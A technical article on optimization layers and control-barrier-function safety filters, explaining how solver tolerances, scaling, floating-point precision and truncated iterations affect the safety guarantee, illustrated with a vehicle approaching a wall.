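# Inexact solvers, real-time limits and the safety guarantees of optimization layers

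## What an optimization layer guarantees, and under what conditions

An optimization layer is a final stage of a controller or neural network that outputs the solution of a small constrained optimization problem. The earlier layers supply the problem's data, and the solution satisfies the constraints by definition. An ordinary network layer multiplies, adds and applies a simple nonlinear function, which doesn't by itself keep the output within prescribed limits. In *OptNet*, Amos and Kolter (2017) built optimization layers from quadratic programs (QPs), which minimize a quadratic cost under linear constraints, and worked out how to train a network through them.

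Controllers for physical machines often use an optimization layer as a safety filter, which changes a proposed action as little as possible so that it meets safety constraints. In *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues allow the proposed action to come from a hand-designed controller, a learned one or a human operator. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a learned policy paired with a QP filter as a dominant template in barrier-based safe reinforcement learning. Safety is hard to prove for a network with millions of weights, but when a filter corrects the network's output, the proof only has to cover a much smaller problem.

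That proof applies to the exact solution. *Efficient differentiable quadratic programming layers* (2021) describes an optimization layer as a function from the problem data to the optimal solution. This is mathematically correct, but in code the layer runs an iterative algorithm, and the machine acts on whatever the algorithm has produced by the end of the control period (the fixed time between two successive actions).

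### The quadratic program and its solution

With u for the action, the general QP is

minimize ½ uᵀPu + qᵀu, subject to Au = b and Gu ≤ d.

The matrix P is positive semidefinite, so the problem is convex and any local minimum is also a global one. A safety filter minimizes ½‖u − u_nom‖², half the squared distance between the action u and the proposed action u_nom. Up to a constant, this is the same cost with P equal to the identity matrix and q = −u_nom. Actuator limits and safety constraints become rows of G and d.

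To recognize a solution, one attaches a number called a multiplier to each constraint, ν for the equalities and λ for the inequalities. A point u* solves the QP exactly when multipliers exist that satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions:

- stationarity: Pu* + q + Aᵀν + Gᵀλ = 0, so the pull of the cost and the push of the constraints cancel;
- primal feasibility: Au* = b and Gu* ≤ d, so the action satisfies every constraint;
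- dual feasibility: λ ≥ 0, so an inequality can push only towards its permitted side;
- complementarity: λᵢ(Gu* − d)ᵢ = 0 for every i, so an inequality pushes only where the solution touches it.

The constraints that hold with equality at the solution form the active set. In a safety filter, P is positive definite, so the problem has at most one solution.

### The barrier condition

A wrong steering angle that lasts a fraction of a second does not put a car off the road at once. It can, however, bring the car into a state from which no steering will keep it on, as Wabersich and colleagues explain, and so the constraint on today's action has to take account of tomorrow's trouble. A control barrier function (CBF) does this with a single inequality. Take a system with state x and dynamics ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, and a function h of the state that is non-negative where the state is safe. The safe set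 is C = {x : h(x) ≥ 0}, and the CBF condition on the action is

∇h(x)ᵀ(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The left side is the rate of change of h under the action u. On the right, α is a continuous, strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. This lets h fall quickly far inside the safe set, only slowly near the boundary, and not at all on the boundary. Wabersich and colleagues compare the effect to braking. The function h is a CBF only if, at every state in question, some admissible action satisfies the inequality. Since u enters linearly, the condition adds one row to G.

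Most of these filters rely on a result that Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*. If h is a CBF, any Lipschitz controller that satisfies the inequality at every state makes C forward invariant, meaning that a system that starts in C stays there. A Lipschitz controller's action changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the state, which ensures that the motion exists and is unique. The core of the argument is short for the linear choice α(h) = αh with a constant α > 0, which *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) also uses. If ḣ ≥ −αh, the product h·e^(αt) never decreases, so h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), which is nonnegative if h(0) is.

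The theorem covers any controller that meets the CBF inequality, optimal or not. Primal feasibility is therefore the only KKT condition that matters for safety; the others make the action the nearest safe one. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) gives a more practical version. It assumes that the motion of the controlled system exists, and it requires the input the actuators apply, whether or not a QP produced it, to meet the input limits and the CBF inequality at almost every instant.

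### A vehicle and a wall

Suppose a vehicle drives straight at a wall at commanded speed v, and its distance from the wall is h. Then ḣ = −v, and the CBF condition becomes v ≤ αh. Suppose also that α is 2 per second, the network always outputs 1 m/s, and the control period is 50 ms. The filter changes nothing until the vehicle is half a metre from the wall. At h = 0.2 m, the limit is 0.4 m/s. At 1 m/s, the vehicle would hit the wall from there in 0.2 s, or four control periods.

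The QP is to minimize ½(v − 1)² subject to v ≤ 0.4, and its KKT conditions are

v − 1 + λ = 0, v ≤ 0.4, λ ≥ 0, λ(v − 0.4) = 0.

Setting λ = 0 gives v = 1 m/s, which exceeds the limit. The limit must therefore be active, so v = 0.4 m/s and λ = 0.6. The vehicle holds this speed for 50 ms and covers 2 cm. The next problem then has h = 0.18 m and a limit of 0.36 m/s. Each period reduces the remaining distance by a tenth.

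*Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) extends this case-by-case reasoning to any number of barrier constraints. Each candidate active set has its own formula for the action, valid in its own region of the state space. The number of candidate sets grows combinatorially with the number of constraints, so larger filters usually need a search.

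### Plans instead of a barrier

A CBF reduces future safety to one inequality, whereas model predictive control (MPC) plans a sequence of actions under constraints at each period and applies only the first. In the predictive filters that Wabersich and colleagues describe, the first action should be as close as possible to the proposal, and the plan must end in a terminal set where a known controller keeps the system safe. Removing the first action from a plan and appending a known safe action gives the shifted plan, which can be used in the next period. If the vehicle's plan was 0.4, 0.36 and 0.324 m/s, the shifted plan is 0.36, 0.324 and 0 m/s. When the model is exact, the shifted plan satisfies all the constraints of the new problem, so a problem that was feasible once stays feasible. However, in a pendulum example with a 20-step plan, Wabersich and colleagues put the online computation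 multiple orders of magnitude above that of the simpler filters.

### How the solvers proceed

The vehicle's QP has one unknown. A walking robot's MPC problem is of another size: from the formulas that Dinh (2025), in *Real-Time QP Solvers*, gives for a legged robot, four feet on the ground and a ten-step plan make 250 unknowns. Three families of solvers do most of this work. (Dinh counts augmented-Lagrangian and proximal methods as a further family.)

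An active-set method starts with a guess about which constraints hold with equality. It treats those as equations, ignores the rest and solves the linear system. If the solution violates an ignored constraint, the method adds that constraint to the set; if a multiplier is negative, it drops the corresponding constraint. Then it solves again. *On Real-Time Feasibility of High-Rate MPC using an Active-Set Method on Nano-Quadcopters* (2026) describes most of the work as a combinatorial search for the right set. For the vehicle, starting with an empty set gives v = 1, which violates the limit. Adding the limit gives v = 0.4 with λ = 0.6, which is the exact solution. Most searches take longer, and the worst case grows exponentially with the number of constraints. *ODYN* (2026), which presents a rival solver, notes that active-set solvers may need many iterations when the active set changes a lot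 from one problem to the next.

Interior-point methods approach the solution from inside the permitted region. In the basic version, the solver adds a term −σ·log(distance to the limit) to the objective for each inequality and gradually lowers the weight σ. The term grows without bound as the distance approaches zero. (This logarithmic barrier is part of the solver and is not the CBF.) For the vehicle, the minimizer is 0.264 m/s at σ = 0.1, 0.384 m/s at σ = 0.01 and 0.398 m/s at σ = 0.001. In practice, solvers lower σ before they have fully solved each of these subproblems. The solver that Amos and Kolter wrote for their layers updates the action, the multipliers and the distances to the limits together, and solves linear systems at each iteration to reduce the errors in the KKT conditions. Interior-point methods reach an accurate solution in few iterations, but each iteration takes a lot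 of computation, and a good starting point helps little unless the method is designed to use one.

First-order methods need less computation per iteration but more iterations. *OSQP* (Stellato, Banjac and colleagues, 2017) describes an operator-splitting solver that keeps two copies of the constrained quantities. One copy is computed from the action and can violate the limits, while the other always satisfies them. Each iteration solves a linear system for the first copy, clips the second to the limits, and changes the multipliers in proportion to the remaining difference between the copies. The system's matrix usually stays the same, so the solver can factorize it once and reuse the factors. The difference between the copies is the primal residual, the solver's measure of how much the iterate (the current approximate solution) violates the constraints. With a step size of 1, a start from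 zero and the method's refinements left out, the vehicle's speed over successive iterations is 0.5, 0.65, 0.525, 0.4625 and 0.431 m/s. From the second value on, the excess over the 0.4 m/s limit halves at every iteration. The excess never reaches zero, but Stellato and colleagues show that their method's residuals converge to zero in the limit.

### When the theorem covers the executed action

Dinh observes that nonlinear controllers in real-time use almost never run their optimization to convergence: they solve one QP per sampling instant, apply the result at once and let the next instant correct it. That may control a robot very well. For the invariance theorem to cover the action that the machine executes, however, all of the following must hold:

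1. The problem is feasible.
2. The returned point satisfies the constraints.
3. It arrives within the control period.
4. It is still valid when the actuators apply it.

If one of these conditions fails, the controller needs an action from another source, such as the shifted plan. Model error and a wrongly chosen safe set are separate limits, because even an exact solution delivered on time guarantees only that the modeled system stays in the chosen set.

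Whether the QP stays feasible depends partly on the design. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) lists feasibility along the whole trajectory among the premises of the guarantee, since the filter returns nothing at a state where no admissible action meets the constraint. Autenrieb and colleagues give an exact test for one barrier constraint aᵀu ≥ b with separate upper and lower limits on each actuator. The problem is feasible if and only if aᵀu is at least b when every actuator is set to the limit that raises aᵀu most. A problem that passes this test now can still become infeasible later. If the vehicle could not drive slower than 0.3 m/s, the problem would be feasible at h = 0.2 m, and the filter would return 0.4 m/s as before. Three periods later, the constraint would limit speed to 0.29 m/s, which is below the vehicle's minimum. Distance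 to the wall is therefore not a valid CBF for such a vehicle. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) gives conditions that ensure feasibility for all time in linear systems with suitable structure.

Designers often add a slack variable, which permits but penalizes constraint violations, so that the problem always has a solution. The guarantee then holds only while the slack is zero. A solver can also fail when a solution exists, so an error message does not prove infeasibility. In a benchmark by Autenrieb and colleagues, a standard interior-point solver failed to report success on seven of 1,920 feasible problems, all seven close to the limit of what the actuators could achieve.

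Most numerical shortcuts threaten the guarantee because they can return a point that violates the constraints. For the vehicle, 0.41 m/s is much closer to the optimum than 0.3 m/s, but the theorem applies only to 0.3 m/s because 0.41 m/s exceeds the limit. Solver tolerances allow small violations by design, and rounding can hide one. Truncation, which means stopping an iterative solver before it meets its own convergence test, can leave a large violation. An amortized solver, a neural network that outputs approximate solutions directly from the problem data, has nothing in its plain form to prevent violations of any size.

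Meeting every deadline depends on the slowest solve, which can take much longer than the average. In a two-obstacle example in *Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections* (2026), a standard CBF-QP solver took 0.66 ms per step on average and 20 ms at worst. These timings come from one solver on one machine, but a thirtyfold difference is enough reason to examine the slowest solves. A 20 ms solve would fit within the vehicle's 50 ms control period. However, Ames and colleagues report QP-based controllers running at 200 Hz to 1 kHz on walking robots and scale cars, where the same solve would last 4 to 20 control periods. Mestres and colleagues give missed updates as one reason to avoid online solvers in flight control. A poor starting point or an abrupt change in the active set can cause a missed update even when the typical solve is short.

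An action can also be correct and computed on time but out of date when it is applied. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that a robot's body and surroundings keep moving while the computer senses and calculates, so delay breaks the last condition even if the solver is perfect. Holding an action constant also breaks it, to a smaller extent. The vehicle computes 0.4 m/s at h = 0.2 m, but by the end of the period it is at 0.18 m, where the CBF inequality permits only 0.36 m/s. It still does not reach the wall, because each period uses up only a tenth of the remaining distance, and with these dynamics it would not reach the wall for any period shorter than half a second. This follows from the example's dynamics and not from the continuous-time theorem. In a simulation by Autenrieb and colleagues of an aircraft with a limit on its angle of attack, the filter solved 2,200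 QPs at 10 ms intervals, all of them feasible, and the angle stayed within the limit at every recorded instant. Without the filter, it exceeded the limit by 0.172 rad. They claim safety only at the recorded instants, not between them.

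## Setting tolerances and number precision

A QP solver returns the status "solved" once its residuals are smaller than its set tolerances, so its solution may still violate the constraints slightly. That violation can amount to half a millimetre or a quarter of a metre, depending on the units of the problem and the barrier function. The status code does not account for either of these factors.

### What a solver means by "solved"

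OSQP's *The solver* defines the stopping test of the first-order solver that Stellato and colleagues developed. In its notation, x is the action, every constraint has the form l ≤ Ax ≤ u, and z is the copy of Ax that always stays between the limits. The solver compares the largest entry of the primal residual Ax − z with

ε_prim = ε_abs + ε_rel · max(‖Ax‖∞, ‖z‖∞),

where ε_abs is the absolute tolerance, ε_rel is the relative tolerance and ‖·‖∞ is the largest absolute value in a vector. Since z never leaves the limits, Ax can exceed them by at most ε_prim in any row. A similar test covers the dual residual, which measures the error in stationarity and has no bearing on safety.

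OSQP's *Solver settings* lists 10⁻³ as the default for both tolerances. For the vehicle at h = 0.2 m, where the limit is 0.4 m/s, ε_prim is 0.001 + 0.001 × 0.4 = 0.0014 m/s, so the solver may return 0.4014 m/s and report success. The actual error is often much smaller. The simplified iteration shown earlier for the vehicle first passes this test at its tenth step, with 0.401 m/s. But by default OSQP runs the test only every 25 iterations, and by the 25th the speed exceeds the limit by only 3 × 10⁻⁸ m/s. On a harder problem, the solver can stop right at the tolerance.

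The relative term needs care because the largest value in any row loosens the tolerance for every row. Suppose the vehicle's QP also chooses a drive force, and the force is currently 500 N. Then ε_prim is about 0.001 + 0.001 × 500 = 0.501, and this tolerance also applies to the speed limit. The solver could return 0.9 m/s where the limit is 0.4 m/s and still report "solved". With the force in kilonewtons, the same settings give a tolerance of 0.0015.

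Other solvers have different defaults. Clarabel, an interior-point solver, has a feasibility tolerance of 10⁻⁸. JuMP's *Tolerances and numerical issues*, a tutorial for an optimization package in the Julia language, gives 10⁻⁷ for the solver HiGHS and 10⁻⁴ for SCS, a first-order solver. Each solver defines its own test, so these numbers are only roughly comparable. The software that calls the solver may also replace the defaults. CVXR's *Dealing with Solver-Specific Parameters* shows that this R package runs OSQP with tolerances of 10⁻⁵ and a limit of 10,000 iterations, while OSQP's own defaults are 10⁻³ and 4,000. An engineer who tests a filter in R with CVXR and then deploys it in C with OSQP's defaults therefore loosens the tolerances by a factor of 100.

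OSQP's *Status values and errors* lists "solved inaccurate" for a point that passes only when the tolerances are ten times as large. For the vehicle, this allows an excess of up to 0.014 m/s. Clarabel has a reduced-accuracy level with a feasibility tolerance of 10⁻⁴, which is 10,000 times its normal one. Code that treats full-accuracy and reduced-accuracy solutions alike therefore needs a margin for the looser tolerance. OSQP has separate codes for reaching the iteration limit and the time limit, and neither bounds the violation.

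A small residual also does not imply that the action is close to the exact solution. In a JuMP example with 8,192 variables, SCS reports "solved" and returns 0.00003 for a variable whose exact value is 0.848. Its solution violates no constraint by more than 0.00005. A controller can therefore be safe to within its tolerance and still behave quite differently from the exact filter its designer simulated.

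### From a residual to a distance

Suppose that the executed action violates the CBF condition by at most ε, so that ḣ ≥ −αh − ε. Adding αh to both sides and multiplying by e^(αt) gives

d/dt (h·e^(αt)) ≥ −ε·e^(αt).

Integrating from 0 to t and dividing by e^(αt) gives

h(t) ≥ e^(−αt)h(0) − (ε/α)(1 − e^(−αt)).

If the system starts in the safe set, the first term is non-negative and the second stays below ε/α, so the penetration is always less than ε/α. With ε = 0.001 m/s and α = 2 per second, this bound is 0.5 mm.

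The error does not build up over time, because the CBF condition requires more correction the further h falls below zero. At h = −0.5 mm, the exact limit is −0.001 m/s, so the vehicle has to back away. A violation of 0.001 m/s cancels this and leaves the vehicle standing still. The result is the same with the 50 ms control period. Each period turns h into 0.9h − 0.05ε, which settles at −ε/2, again 0.5 mm past the wall. Starting from 0.2 m, the vehicle touches the wall after 57 periods, or just under three seconds, whereas with exact solutions it never touches the wall.

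If a vehicle cannot reverse, the QP becomes infeasible as soon as h is negative, because the CBF condition then requires a negative speed. The bound ε/α holds only if the problem still has a solution slightly outside the safe set. A margin that keeps h non-negative avoids this infeasibility.

The value of α matters as much as the tolerance. If α varies with the state, the bound has to use its smallest value. If α is a nonlinear function, extended to negative h, the worst case is the h at which α(h) = −ε. For α(h) = h³ and ε = 0.001, this is h = −0.1, a penetration of 10 cm if h is in metres. The cubic is valid for the exact theorem, but it is so flat near zero that a tiny constraint violation lets the system drift a long way before the correction offsets the violation.

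The conversion is different for a predictive filter because the model enters the QP as equality constraints, one set for each step of the plan, and the solver satisfies these only to within its tolerance. If the vehicle's planned distance may be wrong by 1 mm at each step, a 20-step plan can end 2 cm from where the model would put it. In an unstable system, early errors also grow along the plan.

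### Scaling, and how to choose the numbers

Multiplying a constraint by a positive constant does not change its meaning, but it changes how much violation a tolerance permits. If the vehicle's row v ≤ 0.4 reaches the solver as 0.01v ≤ 0.004, a tolerance of 0.001 lets 0.01v rise to 0.005, so v can reach 0.5 m/s. The permitted excess grows from 0.001 to 0.1 m/s, and the worst penetration from 0.5 mm to 5 cm. The factor can be introduced unintentionally. It appears if the designer measures h in hundreds of metres, and a network that outputs normalized constraint rows can also introduce it.

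As a rule of thumb, JuMP recommends keeping most coefficients between 10⁻³ and 10⁶, and the ratio of the largest to the smallest in any row or column below 10⁶. The row 0.01v ≤ 0.004 meets both recommendations. They help the solver work reliably, but they do not replace converting the tolerance into a distance.

Many solvers also rescale the problem internally. A point can pass the test on the rescaled problem and fail it on the original one. JuMP cites the commercial solver CPLEX, which has a status for an optimal solution "with infeasibilities after unscaling". OSQP rescales by default but applies its test to the unscaled residuals unless the user changes a setting. Using unscaled residuals undoes only the solver's own scaling, so a factor of 0.01 in the original data remains.

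An engineer can set the numbers in this order:

1. Write each safety constraint in physical units and find the factor between that row and the one the solver receives. Divide the tolerance by this factor. If the relative tolerance is not zero, include it at the largest value that any row can take. OSQP allows a relative tolerance of zero, which makes this step easier.
2. Divide the result by the smallest value of α, and convert h into a distance if it is something else, such as a squared distance.
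3. Decide how much penetration the machine can bear and work backwards. If the vehicle may pass the wall by 0.1 mm, ε is 0.0002 m/s. In the row multiplied by 0.01, the tolerance has to be 2 × 10⁻⁶.
4. If no penetration is acceptable, tighten the constraint by ε and solve with v ≤ αh − ε. The worst point that the solver accepts then satisfies v ≤ αh.
5. Before applying the action, evaluate the original constraint in physical units.

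Tightening the row in the fourth step is the same as moving the wall towards the vehicle by ε/α, since αh − ε = α(h − ε/α). As long as the tightened problem remains feasible, a loose tolerance reduces performance instead of safety. With a tolerance of 0.1 m/s, the vehicle has to treat the last 5 cm before the wall as part of the wall.

The tightest tolerance is rarely the best choice because accuracy takes time. In JuMP's example, lowering the absolute tolerance of SCS from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ corrected the wrong answer but raised the iterations from 75 to 400 and the total time from 0.06 to 0.25 s. The vehicle's simplified first-order iteration halves its error each time, so a thousandfold improvement takes ten more iterations. OSQP also has an optional polishing step, off by default, which guesses the active set from the final iterate and solves one more linear system. For the vehicle, a correct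 guess gives exactly 0.4 m/s. If the guess is wrong, OSQP returns the unpolished point, so the margin still has to cover that case.

The check in the fifth step multiplies the constraint matrix by the action once, which takes far less computation than the solve. It guards against mistakes in the first four steps and in the solver itself. For example, Greenstone (2017), in *adherence to constraints*, described variables with a lower bound of zero that OSQP returned at about −0.0006 with the default settings. When he made the tolerances ten times smaller, the status was still "solved", but the violation grew to −0.004. In reply, Stellato first asked him to install a newly patched version. Current versions may well behave better, but a controller that checks its own constraints does not have to rely on that.

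### Rounding errors in an active-set solver

The calculations so far have assumed exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Double precision keeps about 16 significant decimal digits, and single precision about 7. Near 500, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 0.00003 apart, so a solver cannot meaningfully test a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ on a row with terms of that size. Rounding can also introduce error before the solver starts. If the vehicle finds h by subtracting two map coordinates near 1,000 m in single precision, the distance can be wrong by 0.06 mm.

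Small embedded computers often need single-precision or fixed-point arithmetic to meet their deadlines. Arnström and Axehill (2022), in *Lift, Partition, and Project*, studied how this affects a dual active-set solver. Such a solver stops if no constraint is violated by more than the tolerance. Otherwise, it adds the most violated constraint to its working set, which is its current guess at the active set. An error in the computed violations can make it add the wrong constraint. In the worst case, it cycles through the same working sets and never finishes.

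Arnström and Axehill build on earlier certification methods, which cover every state and setpoint that the controller may meet. Those methods divide the space of possible problems into regions, and the solver goes through the same sequence of working sets for every problem in a region. The longest sequence gives the largest number of iterations. Arnström and Axehill add the numerical error as an extra unknown with a given maximum size (the "lift"), divide the enlarged space in the same way, and then project the pieces back onto the original space. The resulting regions overlap because the same state can lead to different sequences depending on the error.

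They applied the method to the predictive controller of an inverted pendulum on a cart, a QP with 5 variables and 10 constraints. In exact arithmetic, 8 iterations were enough to bring every possible problem within a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. With errors of up to 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻³, the worst case did not reach that tolerance within the limit of 15 iterations. Looser tolerances brought the bound back:

| Tolerance | No error | Error up to 10⁻⁴ | Error up to 10⁻³ |
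|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 8 | limit reached | limit reached |
| 10⁻⁴ | 8 | 9 | limit reached |
| 10⁻³ | 7 | 8 | 11 |

Arnström and Axehill conclude that the tolerance should be larger than the numerical error. A very small tolerance is no safer on limited hardware, because it can prevent the solver from finishing. They also found that the worst violation barely improved after the eighth iteration. An engineer could therefore always stop after eight iterations and use the certified violation as ε, if it is small enough.

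The margin has to cover the error as well as the tolerance, because the solver tests a distance that may be wrong. With a tolerance of 0.001 m/s and an error of up to 0.0001 m/s, the vehicle's true excess can be 0.0011 m/s and the penetration 0.55 mm.

The main gap in this certificate is that Arnström and Axehill assumed values for the error bound and left its calculation to a separate analysis of the particular solver. Their result also covers the worst combination of state and errors, so it does not show how often a real single-precision controller would get stuck. Still, the certificate is a much better way to choose tolerances before deployment than trial and error, because it covers every problem in the chosen range.

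### Interior-point solvers in single precision

Interior-point methods have a different weakness, which gets worse as they approach the solution. Let s be the distance to a limit and λ its multiplier. At each weight σ of the logarithmic term, the method drives sλ toward σ at every limit, then lowers σ. The linear system it solves at each iteration contains the ratio s/λ for every inequality. This ratio goes to zero for active constraints, because s goes to zero while λ stays positive, and grows without bound for inactive ones, because λ goes to zero while s stays positive.

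This happens quickly in the vehicle example if there is a top speed of 2 m/s as well as the barrier limit of 0.4 m/s. At σ = 10⁻⁴, the ratio is about 0.0003 for the barrier limit and 26,000 for the top speed, a difference of eight orders of magnitude. At σ = 10⁻⁸, the difference is sixteen orders. A matrix with such a spread is ill-conditioned, so small rounding errors can cause large errors in the solution. Double precision is usually enough to handle this, but with seven digits the solver may step in a bad direction or produce NaN ("not a number"), the floating-point result of undefined operations such as 0/0.

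Arrizabalaga, Tracy and Manchester (2026), in *A Differentiable Interior-Point Method in Single Precision*, avoid the ratio. They replace s and λ with one variable w for each constraint:

λ = ½(√(w² + 4σ) + w), s = ½(√(w² + 4σ) − w).

The product of the two functions is σ for every w, so the solver no longer has to enforce that condition. In the new linear system, the only entries that change between iterations are slopes of these functions. The slopes lie between 0 and 1, approaching 0 for active constraints and 1 for inactive ones. The drawback is a denser matrix.

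The formulas still need careful programming. For the top speed at σ = 10⁻⁸, w is about −1.6, and the first formula subtracts two numbers that are equal in single precision, so it returns zero instead of 6 × 10⁻⁹. When w is negative, Arrizabalaga and colleagues switch to the equivalent form 2σ/(√(w² + 4σ) − w), which avoids this subtraction.

The two versions were compared on projecting points onto regions bounded by linear constraints, which is the same kind of QP that a safety filter solves. In single precision, the standard method returned NaN in 50% of computations with more than five variables, while the reformulated method never did. These computations included a gradient through the layer, which is needed for training but not in a deployed filter. In a detailed trace of problems with 20 variables, 25 to 27 of every 63 standard runs failed while solving the QP, before reaching the gradient,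 so leaving out the gradient would have prevented only some of the failures.

Arrizabalaga and colleagues then trained a safety filter for up to nine agents that had to avoid each other and three obstacles. A network proposed the actions and the barrier gains α, and the QP corrected the actions. With more than one agent, the standard single-precision method failed completely. The reformulated method trained as well as the double-precision versions, allowed training batches twice as large, and had no safety violations in test runs with seven agents, where the QP has 14 variables and 70 constraints. The comparison used only one code base, so another standard solver might fail less often. But the ratio s/λ is part of the usual formulation, so a team that moves such a solver to single precision should expect problems.

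A solver may return a finite answer and still have too loose a tolerance. The single-precision filter used a tolerance of 10⁻³, compared with 10⁻⁸ in double precision. Its barrier for two agents is their squared distance minus 0.49, which keeps them at least 0.7 apart. With a gain of α = 1, the continuous-time bound lets them come about 0.0007 too close at the looser tolerance. But α is an output of the network, and the design requires only that it be positive. If the network output α = 0.01, the agents could come 0.075 too close, more than a tenth of the required separation. The gain should therefore have a lower limit when a network sets it.

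### Constraints that a network generates

The reformulation keeps the changing part of the linear system under control, but the constraint rows still enter it unchanged. If two equality constraints are nearly identical, the system is nearly singular, and no choice of variables inside the solver fixes this. An engineer who writes the constraints by hand can check for this in advance, but when a network generates them, a new input can produce a nearly singular matrix.

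Wong, Kinsey and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond NaN*, searched for such inputs. The last layer of their networks was the solver of Amos and Kolter, and the earlier layers output the matrix A of its equality constraints Ax = b. With full access to the network, they adjusted the input until A had a row or column of zeros. This produced NaN in 98 to 100% of cases across an assignment task, a Sudoku variant and a speed planner for a car. For the speed planner, changing the image of a traffic sign was enough. The planner could also fail without an attack.

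Their defence keeps the condition number of A, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value, within a chosen limit B. Singular values are the factors by which the matrix stretches space along its principal directions. Before the solver runs, an extra layer computes them and raises any that are less than 1/B of the largest. With B between 2 and 200, none of their attacks produced NaN.

However, the solver then works with a different constraint. Suppose the first of two equality constraints has a coefficient of 1 and the second is 0.001x₂ = 0.0005, so x₂ should be 0.5. With B = 10, the layer raises 0.001 to 0.1, and the solver returns x₂ = 0.005. Wong and colleagues prove that the relative error in the solution is at most the original condition number divided by B. Here the bound is 1,000/10 = 100, and the example comes very close to it. The bound is weakest for nearly singular matrices,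 which the defence changes most.

Bounding the condition number therefore keeps the solver running but does not preserve a safety guarantee. It suits constraints that describe the task. Barrier and actuator limits are better taken directly from the physical model, as in the speed planner, whose speed and acceleration limits did not depend on the network. If the network must generate safety constraints, the controller should check the action against the original constraints, not the altered ones.

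That check also catches errors that look like valid answers. Wong and colleagues found library functions that returned finite but wrong results for singular matrices, and such results are harder to notice than NaN. Every "greater than" or "less than" comparison with NaN is false, so a program that rejects an action if its violation exceeds the tolerance will let NaN through to the actuators. Accepting an action only if its violation is within the tolerance prevents this.

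## What a solver returns when its iterations are cut short

A tolerance limits constraint violation only if the solver reaches it. If the control period ends first, the machine executes the current iterate, and which constraints it satisfies depends on the algorithm. Some algorithms satisfy all the constraints at every step. Others violate them until they reach the solution. A few satisfy one group of constraints exactly while violating another.

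### Dual gradient ascent in the vehicle example

A dual method works on the multipliers. It treats a multiplier as the price of violating a constraint, finds the action that minimizes the cost plus this price, and raises the price if the action still violates the constraint. For the vehicle, the sum to minimize is ½(v − 1)² + λ(v − αh), which is smallest at v = 1 − λ. With a step size of 0.5, dual gradient ascent repeats the update

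λ ← max(0, λ + 0.5(v − αh)).

At h = 0.2 m the limit is 0.4 m/s. A cold start sets λ = 0, so the speed is 1 m/s before the first update and 0.7, 0.55 and 0.475 m/s after the next three. Each update halves the excess, and after k updates the speed is αh + 0.5^k(1 − αh). All of these speeds exceed the limit, because λ has to climb from 0 to 0.6 and the constraint pushes too weakly until it gets there. If λ started above 0.6, the speeds would approach the limit from below, but a solver that starts from zero doesn't have that protection. (A step size of 1 would solve this tiny problem in one update. The smaller step imitates the slow progress that is normal when several constraints interact.)

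Suppose the controller runs k updates in every control period and starts each time from λ = 0. The vehicle comes to rest where the commanded speed is zero, at

h = −0.5^k / (α(1 − 0.5^k)).

With α = 2 per second, this is 7.1 cm inside the wall for k = 3, 1.6 cm for k = 5 and 0.5 mm for k = 10. With three updates per period, a vehicle that starts 0.2 m away hits the wall after about 0.73 s at roughly 0.125 m/s.

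The ε/α rule from the discussion of tolerances gives the same distance if ε is the excess where the vehicle stops, which is 0.143 m/s. At h = 0.2 m the excess after three updates is only 0.075 m/s, which would give a penetration of 3.75 cm. The true figure is almost twice that because the excess grows as the limit falls. An engineer who measures a truncated solver's violation only at typical states will therefore underestimate the penetration. The measurements also have to include states on the boundary and slightly beyond it.

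### What other algorithms leave behind

A primal feasible method keeps every iterate inside the feasible set. One example is the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which *Power Control with QoS Guarantees* (Alizadeh and Tabassum, 2023) uses to improve the transmit powers in a wireless network. Each step minimizes a linear approximation of the cost over the feasible set and then moves part of the way towards the minimizer. Since the set is convex, every point on that path is feasible. If the vehicle's solver starts from standstill and moves halfway each time, the speeds are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35 m/s. If the solver stops early, the vehicle is slower than necessary but stays safe. The method needs a feasible starting point and must solve each linear subproblem completely.

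The dual active-set solver that Arnström and Axehill certified stops at the first point that satisfies all the constraints, so every earlier point violates at least one. If the solver is cut short in the vehicle example, the vehicle drives at the full 1 m/s.

The basic interior-point solver described earlier kept the vehicle's speed v below the limit of 0.4 at every stage. However, many interior-point solvers, including the one that Amos and Kolter wrote for their layers, store the distance to the limit as a separate variable s. They keep s positive throughout, but the equation v + s = 0.4 may hold only at convergence. If the solver starts with v = 1 and s = 1, the left side is too large by 1.6. A step that goes a fraction τ of the way to the solution of the linearized conditions leaves a fraction 1 − τ of this error, so two half steps reduce it to 0.4. The speed is then 0.8 − s, which is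 above the limit whenever s is less than 0.4. The action can therefore be unsafe even if every logged value of s is positive. After one full step (τ = 1), the equation holds, and every later iterate respects the limit apart from rounding.

### Πnet, step by step

*Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) builds a layer on operator splitting, which OSQP also uses. The layer projects a network's raw output onto a convex set, as a safety filter does with a proposed action u_nom. For linear constraints, it adds a variable w = Gu and separates the equations Au = b and w = Gu from the limits w ≤ d.

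The layer uses the Douglas–Rachford iteration, which carries a point p with one part for u and one for w. Each step does the following:

1. Find z, the point nearest to p that satisfies all the equations. This takes a matrix multiplication.
2. Compute 2z − p, the reflection of p through z. Clip its w part to the limits, and replace its u part by a weighted average of itself and u_nom. The result is t.
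3. Add ω(t − z) to p, where ω is a number between 0 and 2.

For the u part, the weighted average in the second step is (2z − p + 2σu_nom)/(1 + 2σ), where σ > 0 controls the weight on the proposed action u_nom. As the iteration proceeds, z and t converge to a common limit that satisfies both groups.

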